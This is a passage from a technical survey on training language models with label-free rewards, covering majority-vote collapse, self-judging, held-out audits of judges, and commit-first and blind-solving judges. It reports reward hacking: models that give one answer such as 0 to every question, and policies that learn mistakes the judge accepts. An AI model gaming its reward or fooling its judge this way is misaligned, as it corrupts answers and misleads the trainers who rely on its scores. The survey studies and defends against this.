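Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose β is 1 and the model gives its most common answer 40% of the time. The odds of that answer start at 0.67, and each update multiplies them by 2.72, so its probability rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so these figures are the same whether the majority is right or wrong.

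The theorem of He and colleagues shows that p converges to 1 under two assumptions. The first is that the majority answer never changes, which is plausible with many samples. The second is that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. As p approaches 1, the remaining probability of other answers is multiplied by a constant factor at each update. This factor is e^(−1/β) if each update reaches the optimum and closer to 1 if it does not, as in ordinary training. The solutions that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so the answer becomes certain even if the wording still varies.

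The repeated multiplication also depends on measuring each update's KL penalty from the current policy. If the penalty were always measured from the starting policy, the optimum in the example would remain at 0.64. The choice of reference policy makes little difference when β is small. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set β to 0.001, which makes even the first optimum practically 1.

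He and colleagues checked the theorem on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on each of 25 problems separately, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was correct. In the other three, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. The two corrections happened because the sample with the highest reward was usually correct, even though the model's preferred answer was not.

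### What sharpening does to calibration

The share of samples that agree on an answer is a measure of the model's confidence. Before training, this measure is useful because answers with more agreement are more often correct. Sharpening removes this information. Suppose the majority answer before training is right on 60% of the questions. After convergence, the model gives only that answer to each question, with a confidence of 1. It is still right on 60% of the questions, so its calibration error is 0.4. Its confidence also no longer discriminates between right and wrong answers, because it is the same for both.

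The theorem does not cover P(True), which could still be informative after such training. A model that has come to generate a wrong answer with near certainty may still assign a low probability to that answer being true when asked to judge it.

Rewards based on ground truth also push confidence upward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that, without a term that preserves entropy, the optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct solution. This is a little too strong, because a policy that spreads its probability over several correct solutions earns the same reward. Ground-truth rewards still push probability toward correct answers, whereas majority voting pushes it toward whichever answer was most common at the start.

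### Accuracy rises and then falls

On large training sets, these rewards work well at first. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems (the DAPO-17k dataset) and tested it on other mathematics competitions. Early in training, the majority-vote reward worked as well as or better than training on the correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

All five rewards followed this pattern, but failed in different ways. Models trained with majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly. The probability reward led to very short answers, because it multiplies the token probabilities together and every additional token lowers the product. At 0.9 per token, ten tokens have a probability of 0.35 and a hundred tokens about 0.00003. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, so length alone does not lower them, but repeating a predictable phrase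 raises them, and models trained on them filled their answers with repetition.

The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually failed. When they combined the most stable choices, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They conclude that the problem is fundamental. The evidence for this is good for small models on mathematics, though settings they didn't try might work better.

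The theorem explains the rise in accuracy better than the fall. If the majority answers never changed, the share of them that were correct would stay the same, and accuracy would settle at that share. That would usually be higher than the starting accuracy, because a majority vote tends to be more accurate than a single sample. Yet when He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on majority votes, the share of rewards that agreed with ground truth fell almost to zero by step 200. The majority answers in that run must have become wrong, which violates the theorem's first assumption. The theorem treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them.

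### One answer for every question

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the DAPO problems, with 32 samples per question. Accuracy on other competitions roughly doubled and peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Then the model's self-assigned reward jumped, the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply, and accuracy collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model's output for every question was a few incoherent tokens and a boxed 1.

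This policy is optimal for the reward because if every sample answers 1, the majority answer is 1 and every sample earns the maximum. It works on any question, so the model only has to learn it once, which may be easier than learning to solve hard problems. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, the shared wrong string spread between questions in the same way.

A collapsed model may still be able to solve the problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority voting. At step 846, when the model had to find how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water for a given concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 g and then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque and friction, it derived the right formula, τ₀/k, and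 again answered 0. Both answers received the full reward because all the other samples also gave 0 as the final answer.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar case, in which a model trained on majority votes correctly calculated 142 but then gave 0 as its answer. In these examples, training has corrupted the reported answer, but the model still has the knowledge needed to find the right one. Someone who read only the reasoning might miss the failure, but counting the final answers across different questions would reveal it without labels.

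Less extreme failures are harder to spot. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared training on majority votes with training on correct answers, using 30 competition problems. Agreement among the samples rose much faster with majority votes, and accuracy stopped improving once agreement reached its limit at around step 125. Rising agreement is therefore not evidence of rising accuracy, even when the model does not collapse.

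### Why small training sets hold up

He and colleagues varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384 and kept the number of updates at 600. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the reward. The difference between 32 and 512 held across three random seeds. With 32 problems, the samples quickly agreed on nearly every answer, and the model's KL divergence from its starting point was about half what it was with 512.

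A question stops contributing to the update once all its samples agree. In a small set, this soon happens to every question, but a large set keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree. Shafayat and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy leveled off but did not collapse in a run on 30 competition problems. This makes the rewards safer for test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabeled questions it has to answer.

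Stability does not make the answers true. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was wrong, and the model's samples agreed on them more often. Accuracy on other competition problems still improved. This is a bad result for someone who needs answers to those 32 problems, because the higher benchmark scores can hide the errors.

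It is unclear why training a model on wrong answers to one problem improves its answers to others. He and colleagues suggest that sharpening the model on one problem also sharpens it on others, where its preferences may be right. In their test, training on any one of six problems whose rewards were mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two problems it hadn't trained on. But these were the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, so they were probably unusually easy to correct.

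*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for the explanation in whole batches of questions, examining whether the errors in the reward share a common component. Errors that push the weights in unrelated directions would largely cancel when averaged over many questions, but a shared preference for 0 would not. The paper also notes that some reported gains may come from test questions in the training data or from rewards unrelated to correctness, and it describes the conditions for success as unsettled.

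### The collapse step as a test of the model

Models differ greatly in how long they withstand this training. Rahman et al. found that training on self-certainty eventually failed in every setting they tried, and that majority voting worked only for models with extra pretraining on mathematics. He et al. measured this variation with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with ground truth.

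In tests of seven models from three families, with settings chosen to speed up the collapse, models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers, so a short test run can help a trainer choose a starting model. The seven test runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training with correct answers.

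Finding the collapse step requires labels, because the measure is defined by comparing rewards with true verdicts. He and colleagues describe the measure as needing no ground truth, but that is true only of the training run. The measure also doesn't work as a stopping rule, because the useful part of the training is long over by the time 99% of the rewards are wrong.

### Keeping the labels away from the current policy

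Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. The simplest was to stop training at the peak, which they located with labels for 1% of the training problems. Another was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by the model's success rate or, without labels, by how strongly its samples agreed. This prevented a collapse for three passes through the data. But the reward soon settled near 0.9, leaving little to learn from, and they expect that longer training could still fail.

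Their other method took the majority answers from the starting model once and kept them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with changing labels. Giving the same answer, such as 1, to every question no longer earns a reward, because the labels differ between questions. Fixed labels can still fail, however. When He and colleagues made 1,024 updates on a single batch of old samples with fixed majority labels, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy on three competitions fell to zero.

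In one version of Zhang and colleagues' method, another model rephrases every question, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. An answer that depends on a quirk of the wording then earns less reward. Training was stable on the MATH dataset but still collapsed on DAPO-14k, a version of the harder competition set. The researchers suggest that this is because MATH questions can be rephrased in more varied ways. No rephrasing can stop a model from earning the full reward by answering 0 to both wordings.

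In the other version, a teacher model supplies the majority answers. Its weights are a moving average of the policy's weights, and they follow the policy fairly quickly at first and hardly at all by the end. Training with this teacher was stable on both datasets. The table gives Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on GSM8K and on AMC, a high-school competition, after training on DAPO-14k.

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | AMC |
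|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.2% | 21.1% |
| Majority vote | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| Majority vote on the rephrased question | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Slowly updated teacher | 91.9% | 48.5% |
| Correct answers | 85.1% | 52.9% |

Training on the teacher's labels even beat training on the correct answers on GSM8K, an easy test unlike the training problems, but not on AMC. When Zhang and colleagues froze the teacher, two other models did slightly worse on most tests, so some updating helps. The comparison lasted only about 300 steps. A moving average only delays the feedback from policy to label, so a flaw that persisted in the policy for long enough could still reach the teacher.

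### Correcting the self-confirming bias

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) measures errors in the reward itself. It defines reward noise as the average absolute difference between the reward an answer receives and the reward it deserves. For majority voting, the noise is zero if the majority answer is right. If the majority answer is wrong, the noise is the share of samples with that answer plus the share with the right one, since both groups receive the wrong reward.

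Suppose half the samples give one wrong answer, 30% give the right answer and 20% give another wrong one. Majority voting then has a noise of 0.80, measured as the average difference between the reward given and the correct reward. A softer reward, equal to the share of samples that give the same answer, has a noise of 0.50, because it gives the right answer some credit and the majority answer less than full credit. Both rewards get worse as the model grows more confident in a wrong answer, and training increases that confidence.

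To separate the causes, the researchers trained a small model on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted rewards. More noise slowed learning and, beyond a certain level, caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, as with faulty checkers. Tying the reward closely to the policy's own preferences helped when the majority answer was right but otherwise hurt learning.

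Their remedy trains two policies on different questions and pools the answers. The reward mixes the majority vote with the softer score, giving the vote more weight when the pooled answers agree strongly. The method also leaves out some of the samples behind doubtful majorities, and merges the two policies into one model at the end. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average results on six mathematics tests after training on the DAPO problems.

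| Reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own verdicts | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of samples with the same answer | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two pooled policies | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

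Pooling closes most of the gap to training on correct answers, but the right-hand column shows that every reward without labels left the model less likely to find a right answer in eight attempts than it was before training. This is the expected effect of sharpening, in which the model repeats its most common answer more often and stops giving some right answers that it used to give occasionally. Pooling also can't correct a mistake that both policies make. When the pooled majority was wrong, the reward noise was still 50.5%, down from 65.5% without sample selection.

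The model's own verdicts did far worse here than any measure of agreement or confidence. On the Countdown puzzles, however, He et al. found that explicit verdicts did clearly better than trajectory-level entropy. This is probably because Countdown answers are much easier to check.

Other remedies have helped less or required more resources. Yang and colleagues used the model's confidence to refine the vote and gave less weight to questions whose samples contained very few different answers. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on three tests by about two points, from 51.6%. Training on the correct answers gave 78.7%. The model trained on the test questions, so the last figure partly reflects memorized answers.

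Rahman and colleagues instead changed the model before reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. Majority voting then produced substantial gains, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version had not improved. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not work, even after the same additional pretraining. Although the reinforcement learning used no labels, its success depended on the earlier fine-tuning, where the worked examples had verified answers.

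## Auditing the judge with held-out ground truth

In several of the failed runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy stalled or fell, and the researchers noticed only because they had the right answers. A held-out audit makes this check a routine part of training by comparing the judge's verdicts with ground truth that is kept out of training and hidden from the judge.

### Setting up the audit

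The trainer first sets aside questions with known answers. They should match the training questions in topic, difficulty and format, but no question should appear in both sets, even reworded. Zhou used GSM8K's existing split into training and test questions for this.

The right answers must stay out of every prompt and reward. They can easily leak in when the same code runs training and evaluation, so for the programming task Zhou had a script check each judging prompt for test results.

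At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the current policy generates new answers to the audit questions, using the same prompt and sampling settings as in training. The judge scores these answers exactly as it scores training answers. The trainer then records the share of answers accepted, the accuracy, the true-positive rate T, the false-positive rate F, and a calibration curve, which plots the share of right answers at each level of the judge's score.

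The curve needs to be shown with the judge's two error rates because it shifts whenever the policy's accuracy changes, even if those rates stay the same.

The trainer also has to decide in advance how to count outputs that are cut off or have no readable answer. In a test by Zhou on 30 competition problems, 21% of the outputs hit the length limit and 32% had no readable final answer. The judge–truth gap was 0.143 among complete, readable outputs, but 0.090 when the rest were counted as rejected. Training can change the share of cut-off or unreadable outputs, so a rule chosen afterwards could create or hide a trend.

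### Why the labels must follow the policy

Labels for the starting policy's answers give only the starting F and don't cover mistakes the policy has since learned to make. Dash and colleagues therefore argue that a self-judging model must be calibrated on its current outputs, and that good calibration on a standard held-out set is not enough.

An answer key makes regular audits cheap because it can grade any later answer to the same question. A human label applies to only one answer, so the trainer has to pay for new labels at every checkpoint. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, warns that error rates estimated from a convenient old set of labels mislead when the labeler's mistakes concentrate in certain kinds of content. Training against a judge concentrates the judge's mistakes in this way.

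Held-out questions can also miss damage to the model's answers on the training questions. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong. Its accuracy on other problems improved, but it became surer of its errors on those 32. If the goal is to answer the training questions themselves, some of them need labels too, but these labels must stay out of the reward.

### Telling a changed policy from a changed judge

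Suppose an audit of a live judge shows that F has risen from 0.40 to 0.75. The policy may have learned to write more convincing mistakes, the judge may have become easier to convince, or both. To find out which, the trainer keeps the answers and the judge's weights from before training, then scores the old and new wrong answers with both the old and new judge. This gives four values of F. The numbers in this table are invented.

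| What changed | Old answers, old judge | Old answers, new judge | New answers, old judge | New answers, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Only the judge | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Policy and judge, separately | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Policy and judge, in combination | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

An ordinary audit gives only the first and last values, which are the same in every row. If only the policy has changed, going back to the old judge will not help, because it accepts the new mistakes just as often as the new one does. If only the judge has changed, the old judge is still usable. When both have changed separately, the two middle columns show how much each contributes. In this example, the judge adds 0.15 and the policy adds 0.20.

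In the last row, the new judge is no more likely than the old one to rate old mistakes as correct, and the old judge does not rate new mistakes as correct. The policy and judge have developed a shared weakness. For example, the policy may now add a phrase to its answers that makes only the new judge more likely to rate them correct. Scoring a fixed set of old answers, as Chen and Pan did in their test on images, would miss this. So would re-scoring new answers with the old judge, as Zhou did.

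T requires the same four cells, because without them a judge that has only become more lenient looks the same as one that has become worse at telling true answers from false ones. When the judge gives scores, comparing AUROC on the same answers avoids having to choose a threshold.

The old and new wrong answers may also come from different questions. If the policy has learned to solve the easy ones, its remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where any judge might do worse. Repeating the comparison on only the questions the policy got wrong both times removes much of this effect.

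With a frozen judge, the columns for the old and new judge are identical, so two cells are enough.

### How many wrong answers are enough

F depends only on wrong answers, so their number limits how precisely an audit can measure it. To detect a rise from F₁ to F₂ between two checkpoints, the number of wrong answers needed at each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] / (F₂ − F₁)²

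Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size). The required n is about 325 for a rise from 0.65 to 0.75 and about 1,370 for a rise from 0.65 to 0.70.

Collecting 325 wrong answers takes about 410 questions if the policy is right 20% of the time, and 3,250 if it is right 90% of the time. Having few wrong answers matters less when the policy is accurate, because the judge has less room to overstate its accuracy. Estimating T requires right answers, and the weaker policy gives only about 80 of them in 410 questions.

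Comparing two judges takes fewer labels if both grade the same answers, because only the answers they disagree on affect the comparison. Suppose the new judge accepts 30 of 325 wrong answers that the old one rejected, and rejects 10 that the old one accepted, so F has risen by 6 points. The standard test for paired verdicts, McNemar's test, divides the difference of 20 by the square root of the 40 disagreements, giving 3.2 standard errors. If each judge had graded a separate sample of 325 wrong answers, the same rates would differ by only 1.6 standard errors, which is too little to rule out chance.

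The audit also needs a large sample of wrong answers, because a judge with a substantial false-positive rate F could reject every answer in a small one by chance. If the judge accepts none of n wrong answers, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval (a standard interval for proportions) for F is 3.84/(n + 3.84). Zhou found no false positives among about 380 wrong answers in a run where the judge had to solve each problem itself, so F could still be as high as 1%. If there had been only 38 wrong answers, F could have been as high as 9%.

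Even the 1% bound is somewhat optimistic, because the 380 answers came from repeated runs on the same 128 questions, and a judge that handles a question correctly once will probably do so again. If the judge were either right on every answer to a question or wrong on every one, there would be at most 128 independent observations and the bound would be about 3%. Adding questions would tighten the bound more than sampling more answers per question.

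*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that carry out research projects, gives an example of a sample that was too small. An agent was choosing training data to improve a model's score on IFEval. On 50 prompts, with a standard error of 0.07, one version appeared to score 0.52, up from 0.473 for the untrained model on the full test. On all 541 prompts, with a standard error of 0.021, the fine-tuned models scored worse than the untrained one.

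### Correcting the judge's estimate with a few labels

Labels are expensive and verdicts are cheap, so it is natural to measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct its later estimates. Solving the formula for the acceptance rate p for the accuracy A gives

estimated A = (p − F) / (T − F)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and supply confidence intervals. The estimator remains valid when the policy's accuracy changes, as long as T and F stay the same.

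Self-judged training breaks that condition. With the rates that Zhou measured before training, T = 0.964 and F = 0.651, and a later acceptance rate of 0.92, the estimate is

(0.92 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651) = 0.86

The true accuracy was 20%. The correction lowers the judge's figure of 92% by only six points, and readers who know about the correction may trust the number more.

A confidence interval doesn't help. In the notation used here, the variance given by Lee and colleagues is

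[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − A)² · F(1 − F)/m₀ + A² · T(1 − T)/m₁ ] / (T − F)²

where n is the number of answers the judge has scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labeled wrong and right answers. If T and F come from Zhou's full test set of 1,319 questions and the later acceptance rate from as many answers, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 94%. It allows for sampling error in the old rates, but not for the fact that the rates have changed.

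With the rates from after training, T = 0.965 and F = 0.906, and the unrounded acceptance rate of 0.918, the formula gives the correct value of 20%. But it now divides by T − F = 0.059, which magnifies small errors. If F were off by one percentage point in either direction, the estimate for a new batch of answers would be 4% or 32%. Even with 1,050 labeled wrong answers, the standard error of F is almost one percentage point.

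Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that using the same judge error rates for two models can reverse their ranking. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. In the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. After both models' scores were corrected with one shared set of error rates, Gemma was 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge's discrimination was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. It can also differ between two checkpoints of one policy.

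Fiedler got better results with an estimator called PPI++, which starts from the accuracy in a labeled sample of the current model's answers:

estimated A = A_labeled + λ · (p_unlabeled − p_labeled)

The second term adjusts for the judge rating the unlabeled answers higher or lower than the labeled ones. The weight λ minimizes the variance, and it shrinks toward zero as the judge gets worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A useless judge therefore leaves the labeled accuracy unchanged. On the biology questions, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, and most of its intervals missed the true value.

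How many labels such a method can save depends on the judge. With unlimited unlabeled answers, the best λ reduces the variance by the fraction

A(1 − A)(T − F)² / (p(1 − p))

For Zhou's judge, this is 8% before training and less than 1% after it. The trainer might as well ignore the verdicts and count the right answers in the labeled sample. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can do even worse than direct counting. A condition derived by Lee and colleagues implies that a judge with equal error rates for right and wrong answers needs a discrimination of at least 0.71 before the corrected estimate can beat direct counting with the same number of labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot responses, was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

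Very small samples can make the correction meaningless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried it on one dataset with only three labels for one of the two classes, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23, so its rate of zero could not be scaled up. The correction also fails for a judge that accepts every answer, because T and F are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. An estimate above 100% is still useful, because it suggests that the old rates no longer apply. In Zhou's case, the estimate would have exceeded 100% only if acceptance had exceeded 96.4%.

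### Warning signs that need no labels

Labels will usually be too expensive to collect at every training step, so a trainer may want cheaper signals between audits, though none of the common ones can replace an audit.

A rising acceptance rate is the most obvious warning sign, but successful training also produces one. On Countdown puzzles, acceptance rose because the policy was solving more of them. A rise is suspicious mainly when it is much faster than the policy could plausibly learn, or when the judge accepts nearly every answer on a task known to be hard.

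In the majority-vote runs of Shafayat and colleagues, the collapse came with a sudden rise in KL divergence from the starting policy. This warning sign works best for abrupt failures, such as giving one answer to every question. KL divergence may not jump when a policy slowly learns to write tidier mistakes, and it also rises when a policy learns a useful new skill.

Changes in length can point either way, as they did in Zhou's Qwen and Gemma runs. Among the Gemma runs alone, length was a good guide, with at least 40% of outputs cut off at the limit in the three inflated runs but only 12% and 23% in the other two. Length would not have helped Arunkumar and colleagues, because the average explanation shrank from 65 words to 57 in a run that exploited the faulty checker and to 54 in one trained on the exact reward. The exploit was visible in the number of features each explanation named, which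 the researchers were tracking because they had predicted that kind of padding.

Wan and colleagues propose checking the training judge with a panel of other judges that the policy never trained against. They score the first and last checkpoints with both, then divide the panel's gain by the training judge's gain. A ratio of 1 means the panel finds the same improvement as the training judge, and 0 means it finds none.

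Zhou's error rates can be used to estimate what this check would have shown. The training judge's acceptance rose from 0.72 to 0.92. Qwen3-14B's would have risen from about 0.65 to 0.80, for a ratio of 0.75, and Llama-3.1-8B's from about 0.54 to 0.58, for a ratio of 0.24. The true improvement was zero, so three quarters of the apparent gain would still have appeared under Qwen3-14B. This is because the other judges also accepted the mistakes that the training judge accepted. A second judge's agreement is therefore weak evidence of progress, though its disagreement is a good reason to investigate.

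These signals are still useful for deciding when to use labels. A jump in any of them can trigger an early audit, as long as regular audits continue even when all of them look normal.

### When ground truth is missing or wrong

Many tasks have no answer key, so people have to label the policy's answers. They should not see the judge's verdict first, because it pulls their labels toward the judge, and the audit then overstates how good the judge is. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict, and the paper acknowledges this effect.

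Answers that mislead the judge can also mislead people. Zhou cites experiments by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators. Experts with enough time and access to sources are harder to mislead, but they can label fewer answers. A trainer can also audit the judge on a similar task that has an answer key, such as word problems with numerical answers in place of open-ended proofs, though the result is only indirect evidence about the task that matters.

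Errors in the answer key distort the audit most when the policy is accurate. In an invented example, the policy answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge has T = 0.96 and F = 0.20. If the key is wrong for 2% of the questions, about 19 right answers are marked wrong, and the judge accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 10 of the 50 answers that are actually wrong. The measured F is then 28/69, or 0.41, twice the true value. If the policy were right on only 200 questions, the same error rate would mislabel only 4 right answers among some 800 wrong ones and would barely change the measured F.

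Reading the supposed false positives by hand catches many of these cases. In one set of Zhou's Gemma runs, the only false positive in the main audit was an ambiguous question. Unit tests can also err in the opposite direction, by passing a faulty program. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit by Rajan, who found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, accept an incorrect fix.

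An answer key that covers only the final answer cannot detect bad reasoning behind a correct answer. Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested how well each of their checkers ranked explanations. The checker that used only the final decision ranked the worse of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, no better than a coin flip. An audit that uses only final answers can therefore show perfect accuracy while the explanations get worse.

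Even an exact score can hide an exploit if it combines different kinds of error. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real permission policies, the model that had learned to name nearly every feature got the highest overall score, 0.779. It found almost all the relevant features (0.965), which outweighed the many irrelevant ones it added. The padding showed only in the separate precision score, 0.702. Reporting F and T separately guards an audit of a judge against the same problem.

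### Reusing the audit set

A trainer who audits every checkpoint and keeps the one that scores best is optimizing against the audit, even if the audit's answers never enter the reward. Suppose twenty checkpoints are equally accurate and each audit has a standard error of two points. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring checkpoint would on average appear 3.7 points better than it is. Using the same questions each time makes the errors partly shared, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Using the audit to choose the judging prompt, threshold or learning rate adds to the bias.

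In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how large the effect can become. They generated data in which 10,000 attributes had no relation to the label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They picked attributes that correlated with the label in both the training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It was over 63% accurate on the held-out set and 50% accurate on fresh data.

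Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what an analyst learns from each check against the held-out set. The algorithm compares a result on the analyst's working set with the same result on the held-out set. If the two are about the same, it confirms only that they agree. If they differ, it returns a corrected value with random noise added. The held-out set can then support a very large number of checks, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of checks that reveal overfitting can grow only with the square of the held-out set's size. Applied to self-judged training, Thresholdout would need two labeled sets, one for everyday decisions and one accessed only through the algorithm.

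A simpler option is to reveal only whether a checkpoint beats the best one so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI agents that searched for better ways to train models on eight datasets. The agents did as well with yes-or-no feedback as with exact scores. Because a sequence of such replies carries little information, its effect has a provable limit. With n audit questions, at most 50 checkpoints and at most 7 improvements, the following bound holds for all improvements at once with 95% confidence:

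error in the j-th improvement's score ≤ √( ln(2N_j / (0.05/7)) / (2n) )

N_j is the number of ways the first j improvements can fall among the 50 checkpoints, given that the first checkpoint always counts as an improvement. With 5,000 questions, the bound is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. With 1,319 questions, the size of the GSM8K test set, the bounds are 4.6 and 9.2 points. A small audit set can therefore guarantee little after many rounds of selection, although the actual error is usually well below the bound.

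Ordinary reuse did little harm in these experiments. Even when the agents saw exact scores, results on the reused set stayed close to those on data they had never queried. But when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means, the score at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better than on unseen data, often because the agents had trained on the examples. This suggests that leaked questions are a greater danger to an audit of self-judged training than frequent looks at the score. However, the agents were using the scores to choose among training methods, not among policies that had learned to fool a judge.

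The usual precaution is to keep a second audit set sealed until training and selection are over. *MAGNET* (2026), which describes a system for automated model development, recommends this because the system uses a single evaluation set to analyze errors, select models and decide when to stop. If the chosen checkpoint does clearly worse on the sealed set than on the working set, it was probably selected partly because of chance errors in the working set, and the trainer should report the sealed result.

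## Keeping the judge tied to the truth during training

An audit can show that a policy has learned to fool its judge, but it can't prevent this. Researchers have tested several fixes that change the reward. The ones that worked best make part of the reward depend on something the policy's answer can't influence, such as a solution the judge wrote by itself or a known correct answer.

### Making the judge answer first

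Zhou's judging prompt already told the judge to solve each problem independently, but the Qwen3-4B judge accepted 89% of the trained policy's wrong answers on the smaller test set. Zhou then tried a stricter prompt, which told the judge to work out a solution before scoring and to reject the answer if it was uncertain. With this prompt, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers.

Commit-first judging enforces the instruction in those prompts. The judge can see the policy's answer but must write its own final answer before comparing the two, and the policy's answer passes only if they match. Blind solving hides the policy's answer from the judge altogether.

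| How Qwen3-4B judged the trained policy's answers | Wrong answers accepted | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verdict | 0.89 | 128 |
| Told to solve the problem before scoring | 0.719 | 128 |
| Commit-first | 0.012 | 128 |
| Blind solving | 0.010 | 1,319 |

Blind solving also accepted 97% of the right answers, so the judge had not simply become stricter. The method worked for another model family too. Llama-3.1-8B had a discrimination of 0.08 when it gave ordinary verdicts and 0.91 when it had to commit first.

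Commit-first judging makes two changes. The judge gives its own answer before it assesses the policy's solution, and the solution is accepted only if the two answers match, regardless of the judge's assessment. Zhou attributes the improvement to the order, but these experiments don't separate the effects of the two changes.

### The bound on false acceptances

Let a be the policy's final answer and b the judge's own. If a is wrong, the judge accepts it only when b = a, so b must be wrong too. Therefore

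F = P(b = a | a is wrong) ≤ P(b is wrong | a is wrong) = 1 − s

where s is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong. The true-positive rate T is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got right, since a right answer passes exactly when the judge finds it too.

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy solved about 20%. Even if the judge solved every problem the policy did, it still solved at least (0.93 − 0.20)/0.80 = 91% of the problems the policy failed, so F could not exceed 9%. The measured rate was much lower because two models that are both wrong often give different wrong numbers.

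The bound assumes that the policy's answer does not influence the judge's. If it does, the judge's accuracy without seeing the policy's answer no longer applies. The bound can therefore be used to test for such influence. Under the stricter prompt, the judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers, far above the limit for an independent solver, so it can't have been comparing them with an independent solution. Assuming that the judge did solve and compare as instructed, Zhou calculates that at least 1.2 bits about the policy's answer had entered the judge's supposedly independent one.

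### Blind solving as the training reward

Zhou repeated the self-play training with blind solving as the reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In a second test, with Gemma-3-12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind judge, F on the full test set was 0.5% before training and 0.65% after. The policy's accuracy didn't improve in either test, so the evidence shows that this reward resists exploitation, but not that the policy learns much from it.

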